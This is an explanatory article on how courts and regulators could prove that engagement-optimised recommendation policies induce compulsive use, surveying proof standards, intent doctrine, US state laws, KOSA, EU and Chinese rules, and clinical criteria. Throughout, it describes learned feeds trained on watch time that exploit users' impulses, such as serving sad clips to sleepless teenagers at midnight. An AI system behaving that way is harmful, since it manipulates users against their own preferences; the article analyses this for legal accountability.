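# How to prove in law that an optimised system induces compulsive use

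## What must a test of induced compulsive use prove?

Most large online services use software to pick the next video, time the next notification or word the next chatbot reply for each user separately, and companies commonly train that software on whatever keeps people using the service. Some people come to use these services compulsively. They return repeatedly, struggle to control their use, and lose sleep, schoolwork or other important parts of life to it. Several legislatures now treat causing this as a legal wrong, though their wording differs, and American juries returned verdicts on similar claims in 2026. None of these laws or cases provides an agreed method of proof.

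It is hard to prove that a feed induces compulsive use, partly because the feed differs for each person and changes from day to day, whereas a cigarette contains nicotine whoever smokes it. Another difficulty is that heavy use, the outward sign of harm, can also be the sign of a good product.

### How an app learns what to show

An app might play short videos one after another, with software choosing each clip from an enormous stock. The company's engineers train a model on records of past viewing (who watched what, for how long, at what hour and after which other clips) to predict how long a given user would watch a given clip. The app plays a clip with a long predicted watch time, records how long the user stayed, and adds that record to the data for the next round of training. The result is a learned policy, which is a rule, trained from data, that a system uses to choose what to show,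 send or say to a user next. Engagement optimisation means training such a policy to raise measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time or return visits.

The engineers choose the target and the data, but they don't write the rule that selects the clips. If slow, slightly sad clips keep some sleepless teenagers watching past midnight, the trained policy may well play them such clips at that hour, although nobody at the company ever considered this pattern.

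Short-video platforms rely on watch time as their primary signal of engagement, according to *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026). Watch time is a sensible target if people watch only what they want to watch, because longer viewing then means happier viewers. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) dispute that assumption with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away, so the host cannot tell from the empty bowl alone whether to refill it.

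Their model makes the ambiguity exact. It splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit as the user's welfare. After each item the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$; otherwise it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it. Each item also has a probability $p$ of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next item whatever the reflective self wants. Write $v$ for the average value of an item the user still wants, and $W$ for the value of spending the same time elsewhere. For a user who opens the app at all, these assumptions give

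$$\text{expected session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - W\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In each line, the first term is the session the reflective self would have chosen, and the second is the overrun. A policy can lengthen the session by raising $q$, with clips people go on wanting, or by raising $p$, with clips they cannot break away from. The user is better off in the first case (as long as $v$ exceeds $W$) and worse off in the second. Watch time measures only the total of the first line. If $p$ rises far enough, the net benefit turns negative and the reflective self stops opening the app, which is the model's explanation for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

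The company in this model is trying to make its users happy, and its only mistake is to assume that their behaviour shows what they prefer. The harm can therefore occur without greed, and evidence that a real company was greedy, which plaintiffs like to have, does not prove the harm. The model is theoretical and does not show how often the harm occurs.

An optimised system appears able to increase use by serving people better. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that, in a Netflix experiment, better recommendations raised viewing hours, the number of plays, the number of days with a play and the number of different titles people played. The increase held steady or grew for as long as the experiment ran. The paper attributes it to the system replacing famous but badly matched titles with less famous ones that suited the viewer better. All four measures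 record behaviour, so they cannot rule out that people sometimes watched longer than they meant to. But a legal test that condemned any system for raising viewing would condemn this one, probably wrongly.

### The four elements

A test therefore has to establish more than heavy use and a policy trained to produce it. It needs four elements:

1. People use the service compulsively.
2. That use conflicts with their own preferences.
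3. The policy caused it, and not the person, the content or the interface.
4. A workable alternative would have caused less.

Compulsion and conflict overlap, but a claimant can have one without much of the other. Many people stay on an app when they would rather leave, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) counts even the lost chance to do the laundry as a harm, because small losses add up to years of scrolling. Most of these people have nothing that a clinician would recognise as loss of control. Conversely, someone may score badly on a questionnaire about disrupted sleep and still, on reflection, choose the same amount of use again. Requiring both elements excludes claims based on mild regret and stops courts from overruling people about their own hobbies.

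Causation is hard to prove for the invented app because something other than its policy for picking clips might explain the overuse. A lonely, sleepless teenager might overuse any app, the clips might be gripping in any order, and autoplay might hold viewers even if the app picked its clips at random. These causes are also hard to separate because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, autoplay's effect depends on the content. A test can isolate the policy's effect by keeping the users, the stock of clips and the interface the same, changing only the policy, and measuring how use changes.

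Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, put that idea into a form an auditor can use. Anyone making a causal claim about a recommender must name an intervention, an outcome and a metric that turns the outcome into a number. They write the effect of recommendations on users as $P(O \mid do(A))$, the distribution of users' responses $O$ when somebody sets the recommendations to $A$, rather than just observing which responses accompany which recommendations. For the short-video app, the intervention is a change of policy, the outcome is compulsive use, and the metric might be the difference in its rate between two similar groups. They also criticise most existing metrics of this kind for covering a single step and ignoring how users and recommender shape each other over time. This limitation matters here because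 compulsion develops over many sessions.

The fourth element is the alternative against which the policy is compared. The useful comparison is with another way of choosing clips that the company could run and that would still give people a service worth having. Compared with no app at all, anything entertaining would seem to induce compulsive use. Compared with clips drawn at random, a policy might seem to do so only because random clips are dull and people leave. American courts already reason this way in product cases when they weigh a design's risks against its usefulness to decide whether it was defective.

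### Who has to prove it, and how surely

A standard of proof is how confident a court must be before it accepts a claim. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) that the standard serves to "allocate the risk of error between the litigants". Three standards are relevant here.

Most civil claims need proof on the balance of probabilities, which Americans call a preponderance of the evidence. Public.Law's *standard of proof*, a page of official glossary entries, defines the American version as "50 percent plus". The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires the claim to be "more probably true than not true". Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* defines as evidence that leaves jurors with a firm belief that the claim is "highly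 probable". Courts use it in some civil cases that allege fraud or something close to a crime, because a wrong verdict would damage the defendant's reputation as well as cost it money. The California appeal court in *Mattco Forge Inc v Arthur Young and Co* quoted that reasoning from *Addington* when discussing a 1987 statute that raised the burden of proof for punitive damages. Criminal conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt* approves telling jurors that they must be "firmly convinced" of guilt.

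The parties who might have to prove induced compulsive use face different standards of proof, and what they must prove differs even more. An injured person who sues normally has to meet only the balance of probabilities, but must prove both general causation, meaning that the product can cause the harm, and specific causation, meaning that it caused the harm in this claimant. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) defines both terms. It is a chapter of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025), which American judges consult when experts disagree.

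Studies in the 1950s found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. This is strong evidence that smoking can cause the disease, but not direct evidence that it caused any one smoker's cancer. In *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter of the manual's previous edition, Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) call the step from group to individual "beyond the limits of epidemiology", though courts regularly take it by reasoning from probabilities. Medical experts often take it by listing every plausible cause and ruling out the less likely ones until one remains. For the sleepless teenager, the list would include depression, trouble at home and all the other apps on the phone. Courts call this method differential etiology, and Wong and colleagues warn that it is a legal invention that physicians do not use. They add that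 "reasonable medical certainty", a phrase experts often swear to, means no more than the balance of probabilities in most courts.

To decide whether a substance harmed a particular person, toxicologists ask how much of it the person took in, when and how often. These questions are harder to answer for a feed, because the hours of use are both the dose and the symptom. A log full of very long sessions shows both heavy exposure to the policy and the condition that the policy allegedly caused.

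A state that sues on behalf of consumers can usually avoid having to prove specific causation. In most civil actions it must also prove its case on the balance of probabilities, but its claim typically concerns a practice and the public at large, so evidence about groups is directly relevant. Regulators may have to prove even less, depending on their statute, because they often act on risk before anyone has proved an injury. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) describes how this works for chemicals. Agencies set acceptable risks between one in a thousand and one in a million, which are usually too small for studies of human populations to detect. When data are limited, agencies make cautious assumptions that often push the risk estimate towards the upper end of what is possible. Such estimates are a reasonable basis for setting a limit but poor evidence that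 exceeding it made a given person ill, and courts disagree about how far an expert witness may rely on them.

An auditor who certifies compliance has no legal burden of proof, but needs a written criterion and a stated margin of error. In practice, the burden falls on the company, which must give the auditor enough evidence to sign the certification.

### Why intent is a poor element

Much of the law grades wrongdoing by state of mind. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, has four grades: purpose (wanting the result), knowledge (being practically certain of it), recklessness (consciously ignoring a serious risk) and negligence (missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen). A test that required purpose would miss cases like the sad clip at midnight, which nobody intended, even though an intent to addict people is what makes the conduct sound wicked.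 *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) observes that if liability depends on intention, companies that act through optimised systems may escape it altogether.

One response is to look for intent in the software, but this does little for a test of compulsive use. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) argues that intent need not require a human brain, and that a workable definition would make it harder for a company to deny knowing what its algorithm was doing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also attributes intent to a system, roughly when it reliably acts on its incentives, but insists that designers stay responsible. On any such definition, a policy trained on watch time "intends" watch time whether or not it is harmless, so the label applies equally to a policy that raises $q$ and one that raises $p$.

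Looking at the company is more promising, since courts have never been able to observe intent directly. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility that courts infer from conduct and impute even to corporations, which have no minds. Three substitutes are available.

A test based on knowledge is the closest to one based on intent. American tort law treats people who act while substantially certain of a result as if they had intended it, so a company is in a weak legal position if its own research found compulsive use and it changed nothing. But a rule that requires actual knowledge rewards companies for not investigating. Courts can partly remedy this through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding a fact can, in some circumstances, count as knowing it.

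Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable company would have expected, not on the company's actual state of mind. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and that it hold the people who design and deploy them to a standard of reasonable care. Defendants will reply that no one could have predicted how a particular clip would affect a particular teenager. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that an obscure causal path should not excuse the resulting harm. That seems right for feeds, where the company need only foresee that a policy rewarded for watch time will find whatever keeps people watching, including people who want to stop.

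The third substitute is the choice of training objective. It is the easiest to prove, because someone made that choice and a document probably records it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* notes that one philosophical account of manipulation requires only that the manipulator intend some aim and be reckless about how to reach it. That is a fair description of training on watch time and checking nothing else. The objective proves little on its own, since a service that people enjoy may well train on the same signal. It must be accompanied by proof of foreseeable harm and of an alternative that the company passed over.

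There is a serious argument for keeping a subjective standard where speech is involved. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood the effect of his words, because people who fear liability for innocent mistakes censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear. Their answer is weaker when a company calls its ranking its own editorial judgment, because the company can censor itself for fear of liability.

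Purpose still matters to punishment. A company that set out to produce compulsion deserves a harsher penalty than one that failed to check for it, and a court can consider that difference when deciding punitive damages or criminal charges, which often also require a higher standard of proof.

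## How do existing laws define compulsive use and addictive design?

Legislatures have addressed compulsive use in four ways. Some define it and hold companies responsible for it. Others restrict a feature, usually the personalised feed, without requiring proof that anyone is addicted. The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their designs. China, and the EU in a separate law, prohibit algorithms that influence people in certain ways. The wording of each law determines what a regulator has to prove, and none of the laws below requires proof of all four elements: compulsion, conflict with the user's own preferences, causation by the policy, and a workable alternative.

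### Laws that prohibit the outcome

Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to an age-appropriate design code* (2025) defines compulsive use as repetitive use of a service that "materially disrupts one or more major life activities of a minor", and lists sleeping, eating, learning, reading, concentrating, communicating and working. A company that processes a minor's data owes that minor a "minimum duty of care", meaning its design and its use of the data "will not result in" reasonably foreseeable compulsive use. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

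If Vermont's Attorney General sued the company behind the short-video app, the state would have to show that a minor used the app repeatedly, that this use materially disrupted something like sleep, that the app's design or use of data led to it, and that the company could reasonably have foreseen it. The state would not have to show that the minor had tried to stop or wanted to use the app less. The definition therefore covers a fourteen-year-old who stays up late for a fortnight to finish a novel on a fan-fiction site as well as one who can't stop watching clips. Legislators may accept that for children, whose choices the law often overrides, but it would be much harder to defend for adults.

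Vermont law also provides that the content a minor viewed "shall not establish" compulsive use, presumably to avoid regulating speech. This makes compulsive use harder to prove, because a learned policy affects people only by choosing content. The state would need evidence about how the policy selects content, rather than about the content itself. An experiment that changes only the policy would supply that evidence.

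The South Carolina General Assembly's *South Carolina Social Media Regulation Act* (2026), signed on 5 February 2026 and already in force, defines "compulsive usage" as persistent and repetitive use that "substantially limits" one or more major life activities. That phrase matches the definition of disability in the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the list of activities looks borrowed from there too. This may help the state, because American courts have spent decades deciding how much limitation counts as substantial, but disability law gives much less guidance on what caused the limitation.

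South Carolina's duty is milder than Vermont's. A company must "exercise reasonable care" to prevent compulsive usage, so one that took sensible precautions has a defence even if some minors came to harm. The state must show what a careful company would have done differently, which comes close to requiring it to identify a workable alternative. Goodwin's *South Carolina Age-Appropriate Design Code Is Now in Force* (2026) adds that an auditor must prepare a report on each service after consulting experts on minors' use, and that the Attorney General must publish it.

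By default, South Carolina's Act bars a service from personalising recommendations for a known minor except on the basis of "expressed preferences", which must be a "freely given, considered, specific, and unambiguous indication" of what the user wants. Time spent does not count, and neither do comments or reposts, because people commonly comment on and repost media they dislike. The Act in effect adopts Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that behaviour is poor evidence of preference. But it uses the idea only to restrict recommendations, and its definition of compulsive usage does not take preferences into account.

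Congress has considered versions of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) for several years. The Senate bill, S. 1748, defines compulsive usage as persistent and repetitive use that "significantly impacts" major life activities, and it adds socialising to the usual list of those activities. "Impacts" could include benefits, such as when an app helps a shy teenager make friends. A court would probably read the word as requiring harm, but the drafters could have made that explicit.

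The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) describes the status of the bill (KOSA) in late August. On 29 June 2026, the House passed a package called the KIDS Act, which includes a version of KOSA that has no duty of care but would still require platforms to give minors safeguards that limit features encouraging compulsive usage. On 5 August, a Senate committee advanced its own version, which does contain a duty of reasonable care in designing features. Platforms would have to prevent harms including depressive and anxiety disorders related to compulsive usage, with symptoms that a clinician could diagnose, and "patterns of use that indicate compulsive usage". A regulator would need medical testimony to prove the disorders, but might prove the patterns from the company's logs alone.

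Outcome rules have had a mixed reception in court. Holland & Knight (2026) observe that most challenges to state laws of this type now argue that a duty to prevent harm restricts speech because of its content, and that terms such as "compulsive usage" are too vague to give businesses fair notice. Both arguments have been effective in Arkansas. The state's Act 901 prohibited any design or algorithm that a platform knew or should have known "causes a user to", for example, buy a controlled substance or develop an eating disorder. A federal court blocked it in December 2025, in an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Act 900 prohibited practices that "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors. Axios' *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law* (2026) reports that Judge Brooks thought the vagueness challenge to that phrase was likely to succeed.

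NetChoice, the technology companies' trade association that also challenged Arkansas's law, sued over South Carolina's law four days after the governor signed it. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls the definition of "compulsive usage" vague and the whole Act censorship. By June no court had blocked the law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy* (2026). South Carolina's definition is better than Arkansas's because it specifies how serious the disruption must be, whereas Arkansas's covers "any" compulsive behaviour. Companies still have a practical complaint, because they can see that a phone was active at three in the morning but not whether its owner then slept through class. A definition based on something companies can measure would answer much of this objection.

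Vermont's Act orders the Attorney General to prohibit practices that, in the Attorney General's opinion, lead to compulsive use or impair users' autonomy. The office proposed a rule in August 2026 and took comments until 2 October (*Prohibited Data and Design Practices*, 2026). According to the law firm Gravel & Shea's *Vermont Attorney General's Office Seeks Public Comments on Age-Appropriate Design Code Rules* (2026), the rule would prohibit practices that create a foreseeable "heightened risk of harm", meaning a risk of hindering a minor's control over when and how to use the service. Examples include features designed to increase engagement without user input, and designs that remove stopping cues such as the end of a page. To decide what was foreseeable, the state could consider a company's internal processes, its research and what the industry knew.

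The proposed rule would require the state to prove a risk rather than actual disruption to a person's life. The inquiry would centre on control, which the statutory definition leaves out. Nobody had challenged the Vermont Act in court by mid-July 2026, according to Ungovr (2026). However, the rule is likely to be challenged once it is final.

### Laws that restrict the feature

Nebraska's code often appears beside Vermont's and has almost the same name, but Sanchez (2025), in *Comparison of Nebraska Age-Appropriate Design Code & Vermont Age-Appropriate Design Code*, warned that the two differ greatly in substance. A draft of Nebraska's *Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act* defined compulsive usage in nearly the words South Carolina later used, but the version that passed (Nebraska Legislature, 2025) has no such definition. It regulates "covered design features", meaning anything that will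 "encourage or increase the frequency, time spent, or activity of a user", such as infinite scroll, notifications, or rewards for frequent visits.

Almost any improvement to a service fits that description, including the better Netflix recommendations that raised viewing. The breadth does limited damage, because the main duty is only to let minors switch unnecessary features off, with the most protective settings as the default. Since 1 July 2026 the state has been able to seek penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. (The legislature has since adjusted the Act, as Sheppard Mullin's *Nebraska Makes Last-Minute Changes To Age Appropriate Online Design Code Act* (2026) reported in May.)

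California and New York regulate a narrower target, the "addictive feed". California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) and New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act define it in almost identical terms, as a service, or part of one, in which several pieces of media that users made or shared are "recommended, selected, or prioritized for display" based on information associated with the user or the user's device. Both laws make exceptions for media the user has expressly requested, such as posts from an account they follow. Both prohibit platforms from giving a minor an addictive feed without a parent's verifiable consent. New York also prohibits notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. without that consent. New York's Act takes effect 180 days after the state's Attorney General finalizes the rules her office proposed in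 September 2025.

These two laws use "addictive" only as a label, and neither requires evidence that any child used anything compulsively. To enforce them, a regulator has to show that a feed used personal information to rank user-made media, that the recipient was a minor, and that no parent consented. Engineers could establish the facts about ranking from the code or internal documents, and no psychologist would have to testify.

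This convenient definition is both too broad and too narrow. It covers a policy that finds a teenager clips about chess openings that she is glad to have seen, as well as one that finds clips she cannot stop watching. It omits a feed that shows everyone the same clips in the order that keeps the average viewer watching longest, even if autoplay runs all night.

### Whether a personalised feed is speech

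Feature rules move the need for evidence to an earlier stage. Even if a state doesn't have to prove addiction to enforce the law, it may have to prove something similar when a company challenges the law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

How much a state must prove depends on what its law restricts. Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes three levels of review. A law that restricts speech because of its content usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A law that restricts speech regardless of content faces intermediate scrutiny, so the state must show that the law advances an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. If a law restricts no protected speech, a court often asks only whether some "reasonably conceivable state of facts" could justify it. This last test is so easy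 to pass that California could satisfy it with a plausible theory of how feeds hook children, whereas intermediate scrutiny would require evidence.

The SB 976 litigation is largely a dispute over whether a personalised feed is speech. NetChoice brought the first challenge on behalf of the whole industry. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block any of the law except a provision on the display of "like" counts. Nelson (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote for the court that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on the facts about that algorithm, which an association could not litigate for all its members at once. TikTok, Meta and Google, together with its subsidiary YouTube, then brought their own cases.

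On 5 August 2026, Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to stop California from enforcing the three provisions on personalised feeds, because the companies had not shown that the provisions were likely to infringe their speech rights. According to PPC Land's *Meta and TikTok lose*, Davila reasoned that the ranking systems carry no expressive message of their own, so the First Amendment does not protect them. The Next Web's *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* reports that the ruling likened the feed to a mirror more than a message. On Davila's view, a feed that shows a boy more football because he watched football expresses no opinion, unlike a newspaper editor who puts a story on the front page because she thinks it matters.

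The Supreme Court had left room for this distinction in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It treated platforms as speakers when they select posts under their own content standards, but expressly did not rule on feeds that respond only to how users behave online. Later in August, Davila also refused to suspend the provisions while the companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) quotes his finding that they had not shown irreparable harm from complying in the meantime.

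*A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) argues that the ruling harms platforms' speech rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Minors also have speech rights, including a right to receive information, and a teenager without a personalised feed must already know what to search for. Techdirt (2026) objects that the definition is so broad that it covers basically any algorithmic recommendation, and calls the science offered for an earlier version of the bill "junk".

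A decision to give people what interests them can also be an editorial judgment, as it is at many magazines. Real feeds also do more than reflect users' interests, because the same ranking systems often demote or remove posts that break a platform's rules. If the companies can prove this about their own systems, it seems a serious problem for the ruling.

But the mirror comparison is also doubtful for reasons that don't help the companies. A feed trained on watch time reflects compulsion as well as interest, without distinguishing between them. It also changes what it reflects, because its recommendations shape what users watch later.

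A company that wants First Amendment protection has to claim the selection of clips as its own judgment. That makes it harder to dispute causation and foreseeability by telling a jury that the software made the selection and nobody could have foreseen the result. A company that trained its policy only on watch time has the weakest claim to be expressing anything, and it should also be the most worried about a test of induced compulsive use.

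Courts have not settled how far such laws can go. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit allowed several parts of a different California law, its Age-Appropriate Design Code, to take effect, but kept the restrictions on dark patterns blocked, according to Loeb & Loeb. In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge to a Georgia law restricting social media access for children under 16, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Brooks reached the opposite result in Arkansas. He remarked that parents worried about late notifications already had a free solution in "taking devices away at night", as quoted by Axios. He was reversing the search for a workable alternative by asking whether parents could prevent the harm without any change to the product. His point about notifications is fair, but his solution does little for a sixteen-year-old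 whose parents are asleep.

### Laws that require companies to assess the risk

The EU's Digital Services Act makes companies do the first round of investigation. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to identify and assess "systemic risks" arising from the design or functioning of their services, including their algorithms. The listed risks include negative effects on the protection of minors and "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". Article 35 then requires the platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks.

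Neither article mentions addiction, but the recitals (the explanatory preamble) refer to interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, therefore has to show that a foreseeable risk existed and that the company assessed it badly or did too little about it, but needn't prove that anyone is addicted.

An early case ended before the Commission had to prove even that. In 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that let users earn points for activities such as watching videos and exchange them for rewards. TikTok had launched the programme in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. That August, TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made the promise binding.

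The larger case against TikTok concerns the main app. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and announced preliminary findings on 6 February 2026. The findings cover infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system.

1. **Mechanism.** By constantly rewarding users with new content, the Commission argued, the features feed the urge to keep scrolling and put users on a kind of autopilot. It cited research that this may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaken self-control.
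2. **Assessment, under Article 34.** TikTok had not adequately assessed how the features could harm its users. In particular, it had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.
3. **Mitigation, under Article 35.** TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and created little friction, and its parental controls demanded time and skill from parents. The Commission thought that TikTok should change the basic design, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks (including at night) and adapting the recommender.

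TikTok called the findings false and without merit, and said it would challenge them by every available means. The findings are preliminary accusations, and TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and respond in writing before the Commission makes a final decision. A decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The two indicators, night-time use and how often users open the app, are strong evidence for the charge that TikTok failed to look for compulsive use. The company has both figures for every account, so it could have collected them at almost no cost. They are much weaker evidence that anyone uses the app compulsively, because neither measures whether people wanted to use it less. Night-time use is a fairly good sign of lost sleep in a thirteen-year-old with school in the morning. Frequent opening may come from an urge the user cannot control,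 or from having many friends who send messages.

The Commission also considers the four features together when it reasons about mechanism. That is adequate for a duty to assess risk, because TikTok had to assess all of them. It would not be enough for a test aimed at the learned policy, since infinite scroll and autoplay might account for most of the effect.

Article 38 of the Act could help to separate them. It requires the same platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated analysis of personal data. People who choose to switch to that version will differ from those who don't, so their usage alone proves little, but a company could randomly assign users to the two versions. Since the company already provides the version without profiling, it could hardly argue that such a version is technically impossible.

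The EU may soon add a different kind of rule through a Digital Fairness Act. The Commission is planning the Act to update consumer law, after its October 2024 review identified addictive design as one of the gaps. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and for other addictive features, including infinite scroll and autoplay, to be off by default for minors. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal will become law only if Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it, so the Act cannot yet support a case. If the final text follows Parliament's request, it will resemble Nebraska's law more than Article 34, and regulators will have to prove that a feature was on instead of arguing about the quality of a risk assessment.

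### Laws that prohibit what the algorithm does

China's rules come closest to treating the learned policy itself as the legal wrong. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued provisions on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8 requires providers to review their algorithms, models, data and results regularly, and forbids them to set up models that violate the law or ethics, for example by inducing users to become addicted or spend excessively.

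The prohibition applies to adults as well as children, and it covers the model rather than the interface. As written, it would require a regulator to show that a given model induces addiction, which would call for evidence of causation. But the article defines neither "induce" nor "addicted", sets no threshold and specifies no method, so in practice the regulator decides what is sufficient. The maximum fine is small, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), although the authorities can also order a company to correct its service or suspend updates to it. An American court would very probably find such a rule vague. The rule is useful to a legal test because it targets models that induce addiction, but the test would have to supply the definitions, threshold and method.

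The EU's AI Act is far more exact, and perhaps too exact to be of much use here. Article 5 bans a short list of AI practices outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since February 2025. A regulator relying on it against the short-video app would have to establish each of the following:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
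- Their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

The phrase "objective, or the effect" allows a regulator to prove distortion without showing that anyone planned it, and a recital adds that nobody need have intended the harm. But "purposefully" still qualifies the technique, so a company can reply that it only trained a model to predict watch time and had no technique in mind.

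The distortion threshold is a worse fit, because the words "informed decision" suit a system that deceives people better than one that exploits weak self-control. Someone scrolling at two in the morning may know what time it is, what the app is doing and how tired they will be tomorrow. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self continues to the next clip without any false beliefs. A regulator could argue that a decision made on impulse is not properly informed, and might win, but this reading goes against the ordinary meaning of the words.

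The requirement that people would otherwise have decided differently is the most useful part of the wording for proving compulsive use, because it involves a counterfactual, as does a comparison between two policies. The threshold for significant harm is uncertain. A single hour lost to a feed does not meet it, but a recital covers harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could reasonably add up the hours.

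Article 5(1)(b) is a more promising route for cases involving children. It bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same thresholds of material distortion and significant harm. It requires no manipulative technique and doesn't mention informed decisions. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a game that uses AI to learn a child's behaviour and then offers unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage excessive play. A feed that learned when a sleepless thirteen-year-old was least able to stop would be similar. The regulator would still have to prove that the system exploits the child's age rather than simply being attractive to children.

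### The four types of rule compared

| Type of rule | What must be shown | By whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome:** Vermont's duty of care, South Carolina, the Senate version of KOSA | Repeated use that disrupts a major life activity; a link to the design; foreseeability or lack of reasonable care | State attorneys general, and the Federal Trade Commission under KOSA | Disruption is hard to observe, and companies can attack the terms as vague. The definitions ignore users' preferences |
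| **Feature:** SB 976, New York's SAFE for Kids Act, Nebraska | That the service gave a minor the feature without the required consent or controls | State attorneys general | Covers harmless personalisation and omits other gripping designs. Evidence of harm may still be necessary to defend the law in court |
| **Duty to assess risk:** Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act | A foreseeable risk, and an inadequate assessment of it or an inadequate response | The company assesses; the European Commission proves the failure | Can punish poor investigation without establishing that the policy causes compulsive use |
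| **Effect or purpose of the algorithm:** China's Article 8, Article 5 of the EU AI Act | In China, a model that induces addiction. In the EU, manipulation or exploited vulnerability, material distortion and significant harm | China's internet regulators; national authorities in the EU | China sets no threshold or method. The EU's main ban fits deception better than loss of control |

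## How do clinicians and researchers tell compulsive use from heavy use?

Clinicians look for loss of control and damage to the rest of a person's life, and give much less weight to hours of use. They diagnose gambling disorder and gaming disorder this way. Compulsive social media use has no diagnosis of its own, so anyone trying to prove compulsive use of a feed has to borrow criteria from those two disorders or rely on a questionnaire.

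### The criteria for gambling and gaming

Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, a person has gambling disorder if the gambling causes significant impairment or distress and at least four of the following apply within a year:

- They need to bet more and more money to get the same excitement.
- Cutting down makes them restless or irritable.
- They have repeatedly tried and failed to control, reduce or stop their gambling.
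- They think about gambling much of the time.
- They often gamble when they feel distressed.
- They chase their losses, returning another day to win the money back.
- They lie to hide how much they gamble.
- They have endangered or lost a relationship, a job or an educational opportunity over it.
- They rely on other people for money to get out of the financial trouble it caused.

None of these criteria sets a number of hours. Three of them concern money, so a clinician can check them against financial records. A user of a free feed has no losses to chase, so the clinician depends more on what the user and the family report.

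ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. *Alcohol, Drugs and Addictive Behaviors in ICD-11* (Saunders, 2025) reports that the WHO published its detailed diagnostic requirements in 2024. A patient with gaming disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates it despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair family life, education, work or another important area, normally over at least 12 months. The WHO warns clinicians against diagnosing the disorder merely because somebody games persistently. The American manual, the DSM, lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. A patient must meet five of the nine proposed criteria.

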